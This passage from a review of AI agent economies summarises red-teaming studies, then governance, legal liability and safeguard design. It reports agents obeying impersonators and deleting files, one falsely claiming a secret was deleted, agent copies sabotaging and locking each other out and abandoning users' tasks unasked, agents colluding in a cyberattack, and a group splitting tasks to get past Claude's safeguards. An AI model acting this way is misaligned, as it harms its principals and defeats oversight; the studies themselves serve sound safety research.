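Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents like MJ Rathbun under closer observation. They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but for two weeks 20 AI researchers could also contact the agents and try to make them misbehave.

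Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches. Most of the harm was instructed or provoked by people who were looking for it. The researchers wanted to establish which failures were possible and did not estimate how often they would occur.

The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but, when asked for the whole email that contained it, handed that over. It seems to have recognised that the request for the number was sensitive, but not to have checked the email for sensitive information before sending it.

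Identity checks were also weak. When a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner, the agent detected the different account number and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, where it had no record of that exchange, it accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. Storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions would help on Discord, but not on a service without a reliable identifier.

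Some agents reported success when they had failed. An agent called Ash promised to keep a researcher's secret and then tried to delete the email that contained it. It had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its local email program, which cut off its own access to email and left its owner without a working email system. Ash then announced that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

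Emotional pressure worked best when the complaint was genuine. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them objected and rejected every remedy Ash offered, so Ash kept making larger concessions. It deleted the researchers' names and details from its stored memory, agreed to leave the server, and then stopped helping other users. But it refused to delete its whole memory file, and it agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened. An apology and a corrected post would have been a reasonable response, but Ash had no sense of when it had done enough.

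The agents could also spread damage to others. A researcher persuaded Ash to keep a link to a "constitution" for the chat server, a document the researcher could rewrite at any time. After new rules appeared in it, Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. After the two-week trial, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was planning violence. Ash sent the false warning to its email contacts within minutes. Another agent, MJ Rathbun, had attacked someone's reputation without any such request.

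The agents resisted some attacks well. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands, and others refused to forge an email or alter stored messages. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to him and another agent, Mira, and warned her. Mira had already complied, but decided to refuse such requests in future. Most of the teams in EVE Frontier did worse, although Doug had the advantage of receiving the same request himself.

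Doug and Mira were less careful in another test, in which a researcher falsely claimed that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account. They rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking whoever was using that account, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, even though both had relied on the same check.

Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a dependable model of whom they serve and whom their actions affect, so they tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent or insistent. Better software could fix some of the failures, but others may be harder to remove because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as parts of the same text. A commercial product might do better than these early prototypes, whose software was unreliable, but it would still receive both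 in the same text.

### Colleagues mistaken for enemies

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents came into conflict without any hostile person involved. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and only one version could be in use at a time.

The agents soon mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They undid each other's work, shut each other out and disguised what they were doing. Nobody had told them to do this, but their incompatible tasks provoked it. This could easily happen in a company if managers gave their agents contradictory orders. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

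Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In successful truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, and many apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human decision. But agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so a person who needed the system before the truce might have found it unusable.

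Agents can also cooperate in ways their principals do not want. Anderson recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated during a cyberattack on another company. In Anthropic's experiment, some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, and it won. The other two accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set without asking them first.

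## Rules and limits for agents in human economies

How much harm an agent can do depends partly on how closely its surroundings are connected to other people's money and lives. The attack on matplotlib's maintainer hurt someone, for example, whereas a bad trade in a replayed market costs nobody anything. Several proposals for governing agents start from how an agent's surroundings are connected to other people.

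### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. People may build an agent economy on purpose, for example as a test site, or it may emerge as companies and consumers start using agents. Permeability is how easily events in the agent economy affect the human economy, and vice versa. Anthropic's book swap was a deliberate market, and the most harm it could do was to give someone a book they didn't enjoy. Agents that shop on ordinary websites belong to an economy nobody designed, with hardly any boundary between it and the human economy. The researchers think current trends lead towards this kind of economy.

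An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, because agents create value only when their work reaches people. No single company can decide how open the whole agent economy should be. If one marketplace limits how fast traders can withdraw money, they can move to another that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a separate currency for agents as one option. People could exchange it for ordinary money only under supervision.

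Their warning example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs probably set off a sudden collapse in share prices. To see how such a crash could affect people, suppose 1,000 households each let an agent invest $5,000 of savings in computing credits. Whenever the price drops 5%, a few agents sell, which lowers the price another 5% and triggers more sales. After ten rounds, the credits are worth about 60% of their original price, and a household that still holds them has lost about $2,000. If each household then spends $500 less in local shops, the shops lose about $500,000 in sales, even if they have never used an agent.

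Different limits would stop different parts of this loss:

- A spending cap of $500 per agent would reduce each household's loss to about $200. The price would still crash.
- A trading halt once the price had fallen by 10% would take effect after the third round, with the price down 14%. Each household would have lost about $700.
- With both, the loss would be about $70.

The halt helps only if the agents are reacting to one another. If the credits have lost value because someone has invented a cheaper chip, their price will start falling again when trading resumes. The cap has to cover an agent's total spending, because an agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can still lose $5,000 in 100 purchases. Neither limit would have helped matplotlib's maintainer, since publishing an insulting article costs almost nothing.

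### Equal budgets and public missions

A market that limits losses can still be unfair, because people with stronger agents tend to get better prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of agent currency. The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another user's goods and leftover currency to their own.

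Suppose Alice and Ben each have 100 credits, and one beach room and one city room are available. Alice values the beach room at 80 credits and the city room at 20, while Ben values them at 60 and 40. If Alice pays 30 for the beach room and Ben gets the city room free, Alice's room and remaining credits are worth 80 + 70 = 150 to her, and Ben's would be worth only 120. Ben's room and credits are worth 140 to him, and Alice's would be worth 130, so neither wants to swap.

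This works only if the agents know what their principals want. If Ben actually values the beach room at 90, he would prefer Alice's room and credits (160) to his own (140), even though his agent reports no envy. Tomašev and colleagues allow a version of the test in which only the agents must be free of envy. That standard is weak, because the agents in Project Swap often misjudged their principals' taste in books. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that a more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and that the auction does not account for people who have no agent.

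A second proposal, "mission economies", would reward agents for progress towards a public goal, such as saving energy on a university campus. Agents could improve the measure without improving anything else. Suppose a building normally uses 100 units of electricity a week and its agent is paid for every unit saved. The agent could waste electricity in the week that sets the baseline, so that the baseline becomes 120, and then collect payment for "saving" 20 units by returning to normal. The taxpayers in the AI Economist found a similar loophole when they shifted income between periods. People must also agree on the goal first, and critics cited in the paper argue that such programmes tend to favour top-down control and chosen winners.

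### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

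Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. They imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose a town has ten restaurants with ten tables each, and 50 people want dinner. If every agent follows its instructions, the first ten can reserve all 100 tables. The other 40 people then find nothing available, although 90 tables will stand empty unless the agents cancel in time.

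Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing between sellers.

So aligning each agent with its principal is not enough. A group can also do something dangerous that no single member would agree to do. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. This got past safeguards that checked individual tasks for harm.

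A common driving standard solves the ambulance problem, and a small deposit would discourage agents from reserving ten tables. But other remedies can work against each other. Agents trained to cooperate readily may also collude more readily, and agents trained to resist exploitation may start more fights. Anderson argues that nobody yet knows how to balance these aims.

### Four layers of defence

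Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, one agent might collect company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, producing a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. This is a hypothesis, but the safeguards they propose would also be useful in ordinary agent markets.

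One proposal has four layers of protection, in the hope that if one fails, the others will still work. The first is the market's own rules, including controlled connections to the outside, identities, fees and trading halts. The second is a minimum standard for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop the agent. The third is monitoring by software and independent people, and the fourth is outside regulation, including liability and insurance.

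One of the market rules is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, agents flooded a shared system with 2.4 million requests. At a tenth of a cent per request, they would have paid $2,400, or about $20 for each accepted request. Agents that cared about cost would probably have stopped much earlier. The tax would also fall on agents with a good reason to send many messages.

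Another rule would make agents deposit a bond before important work and lose it if an overseer found they had cheated. Suppose cheating brings in $100, and the overseer catches 35% of cheats, roughly as Anthropic's monitors did in EVE Frontier, but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents. With a bond of B, a cheat loses 0.35B on average and an honest agent loses 0.05B. Cheating stops paying when the difference, 0.30B, exceeds $100, so the bond must be more than $333. Honest agents would then lose an average of about $17 per task to false accusations. A more accurate overseer would allow a smaller bond and reduce honest agents' losses.

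Safety checks also take time and computing power, so agents that run them may lose business to those that don't. In Magentic Marketplace, a seller whose agent paused for a check would have lost most of its orders to faster rivals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. This would work only if customers, or their agents, chose certified sellers over faster ones.

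### Identity and disclosure

A display name is poor proof of identity. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its own memory and instructions because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a stronger method, in which each agent has a public identifier and a secret key. The agent signs messages with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the identifier. An owner could sign commands the same way, and a stranger without the key could not forge the signature. A marketplace could also issue signed certificates of an agent's past trades.

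*Distributional AGI Safety* goes further and proposes tying each agent's identifier to its owner's verified legal identity. Matplotlib's maintainer would then have had someone to complain to, and the anonymous operator could not simply have started again under a new name. But a signature proves only that a message was signed with a particular key. The key may be stolen, and even its rightful owner may be dishonest or lack authority over the matter.

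Disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI. The players who met Cicero in the online league and the officials who received Mona's emails did not know this. Disclosure can disadvantage the agent's principal, since people may lie more readily to a known bot, as Cicero's later opponents did. It can also lead platforms to exclude the agent. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* describes how the AI company Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a signal that would have shown its shopping agent was active and let Amazon block it. A duty to disclose may therefore need a rule about when a platform may turn agents away.

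### Mandates, records and approval

A mandate sets out what an agent may do for its principal. Wagman (2026) stresses in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that permission to spend is different from permission to judge. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can stay within the budget and still choose a non-refundable fare. A useful mandate would therefore limit the kinds of terms an agent may accept as well as the amount it may spend.

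The protocol in the article's title records the terms a merchant offered and those the agent accepted. It also blocks expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Such a record would help settle disputes like the one in Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, where a customer asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. Without a record of the request, nobody can show whether the agent misunderstood it or the customer changed their mind.

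Requiring approval only for large commitments can cover most of an agent's spending with few interruptions. If an agent makes 190 purchases of $10 and ten of $500, approving only the ten large ones covers 72% of the money with 5% of the interruptions that approving every purchase would cause. But an agent could pay for a $500 order in ten parts of $50, so the threshold should apply to the total paid to each seller. Approval would do little against bad advice that sounds sensible, such as the two-minute rule in EVE Frontier.

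Staged entry means giving an agent more money and more contact with people as it proves itself. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials of small agent economies, such as one that manages a city's delivery vehicles, before any wider release. Earlier failures suggest that these trials should include many people who try to cheat the agent, as the newsroom trial of Claudius did. They also suggest raising the stakes gradually, because the tuned Diplomacy agents kept their agreements until a betrayal offered a large enough gain.

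### Who answers for an agent's deal

In law, an agent is a person who can make binding agreements for someone else. Software cannot be an agent in this sense, because it has no legal identity. The British law firm Cripps regards it as a tool of the person who uses it, so the terms the software accepts bind the user, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them.

American law reaches a similar result through rules for electronic contracts. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that courts must still decide when the action is attributable. Most states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, though Proskauer notes that New York has its own law. Under Ohio's version,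 which Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, people may cancel an agent's transaction under the uniform act if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A confirmation screen could therefore protect the seller as well as the buyer. The user's protection is less clear when an agent fills a gap in its instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of an unwanted order for 100 self-heating mugs.

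Countries without such rules can borrow from UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. By default, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under that rule, the employee whose agent bought a second snowboard in Project Deal would probably be bound by the purchase. The two sides may agree on a different procedure. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

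The general law of agency distinguishes actual authority, which a principal grants, from apparent authority, which others reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. Courts could apply the same distinction to software. When forged minutes led Claudius to make everything free, a visitor who knew nothing about the minutes could argue that the shop had put Claudius in charge of prices, but the forger could hardly argue this.

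For harm outside contracts, a California law enacted in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. If a case like the matplotlib attack came to court there, the operator could not use the defence that the agent acted on its own. Baker McKenzie notes that other defences remain, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

In a closely watched case, Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal computer-crime law because Perplexity's agent shopped in customers' accounts after Amazon had forbidden it. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that a trial judge temporarily barred the agent in March 2026 and that the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban in August, the first such ruling by a federal appeals court. The agent ran in a browser on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers sent it instructions but never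 contacted Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling survived a further challenge in September. The ruling depends heavily on the software's design, so a court might treat an agent that visits shops directly from its developer's servers differently.

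Developers and their customers are also contesting who should pay when agents cause harm. In October 2026, two senators announced a bill that would expose both the builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a major provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Banks offer consumers little protection. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat an agent's wrong purchase as authorised, and recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance.

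Hammond and colleagues point out that nobody may be liable for an agent's harm if neither its developer nor its user should have expected it, and that a court may struggle to divide the blame when several agents contributed. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes treating a coordinated group as one legal entity, like a company. But unlike most companies, a loose group of agents may have no registered owners or assets, so a victim could win the case and collect nothing unless the agents had to carry insurance or post bonds.

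### What the safeguards cost

Logs and verified identities create a detailed record of what people buy, what they can afford and whom they deal with. Cryptography can limit what this record reveals. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a buyer's agent could show that it can pay $500 without revealing that its principal would pay $900. The technique cannot help if the agent mentions the $900 in conversation. To stop one trader from claiming many shares of a common resource, a system can check that each account belongs to a different person. Such checks can be even more intrusive, and one system scans people's irises.

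Fixed costs burden small users most. If a safety certificate costs $20,000, a firm whose agent makes 100,000 sales pays 20 cents per sale, while a craftsman whose agent makes 100 pays $200 per sale. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends scaling reporting duties to a firm's size, though a small firm's agent can still cause a large loss. People without the required identity documents could lose access altogether.

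Human approval also slows trade. If 10,000 transactions a day each need 30 seconds of attention, a market needs more than ten full-time reviewers, and agents could overwhelm the reviewers by sending more. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want software to handle routine cases and freeze suspicious accounts, with people judging only the hardest cases. They also want to keep some of the triggers secret, because agents would learn to stay just below a known limit. But if a secret trigger froze an honest shopkeeper's account, the shopkeeper would not know how to avoid it next time.

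Whoever runs the identity registry and the trading halts can shut a competitor out of the market. The researchers acknowledge that a company, or a powerful group of agents, might take over these controls. Dividing the controls among several independent bodies would reduce that danger but slow down trading halts, which have to work within seconds.
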